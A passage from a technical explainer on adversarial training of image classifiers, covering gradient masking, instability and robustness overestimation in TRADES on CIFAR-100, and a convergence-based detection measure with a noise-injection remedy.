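Smoothing by difficulty seems to add almost 24 points under PGD, but adds fewer than 7 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge an effect like gradient masking and argue that the smaller gain is real. Their argument is reasonable, though the 18-point gap in the unsmoothed network suggests that PGD training had already gone wrong there. With TRADES on the same dataset, smoothing added only 0.26 points under PGD and 1.59 under the stronger attack.

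Weakening the attack used in training can have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues tested a published method that stops the attack early on some images and strengthens it as training goes on. The method raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under PGD by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

TRADES itself can go wrong. Its loss is

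$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

so the label applies only to the clean image, and the second term asks the network to give similar probabilities to the clean and attacked versions. This resembles adversarial logit pairing, some versions of which had proved far less robust than reported. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs compare as follows:

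| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between these two networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, even though its robust accuracy is half that of the other. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced its accuracy far more than PGD did, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Researchers often use PGD to choose the best checkpoint within a run as well, which can favour the epochs where the masking is worst.

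To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted those whose accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack:

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The problem is much rarer on CIFAR-10, where they found it in one of six runs with $\beta = 1$ and in none with 3 or 6. They kept the learning rate constant in these tests, unlike most recipes. When they lowered it during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs with $\beta = 1$ still had the problem, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack, but none with $\beta = 3$ did. The results are therefore a reason for caution about low values of $\beta$ and datasets with many classes. They give little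 reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 record of Bartoldson and colleagues, who used $\beta = 5$ and tested with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack.

Li and colleagues think that the network overfits to the attack used in training. The second term falls if the network becomes more stable, but also if the attack stops finding harmful perturbations. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the perturbations were helping it. When the problem began, the weight gradient of the second term spiked while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady.

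They detect the problem by checking whether PGD has finished its job. If $x'$ is the point where the attack stops and $g$ is the input gradient there, they compute

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

This is the further increase in loss that a linear approximation at $x'$ predicts is possible within the perturbation budget. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel with a nonzero gradient has already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss. A large value means that the attack stopped at a point where it could still have raised the loss considerably.

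Some unstable runs recovered by themselves after a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the measure exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. They also never select a checkpoint from an epoch above the threshold. On the seeds that had failed, these changes raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the regular runs' 20.09%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.63% to 24.50%.
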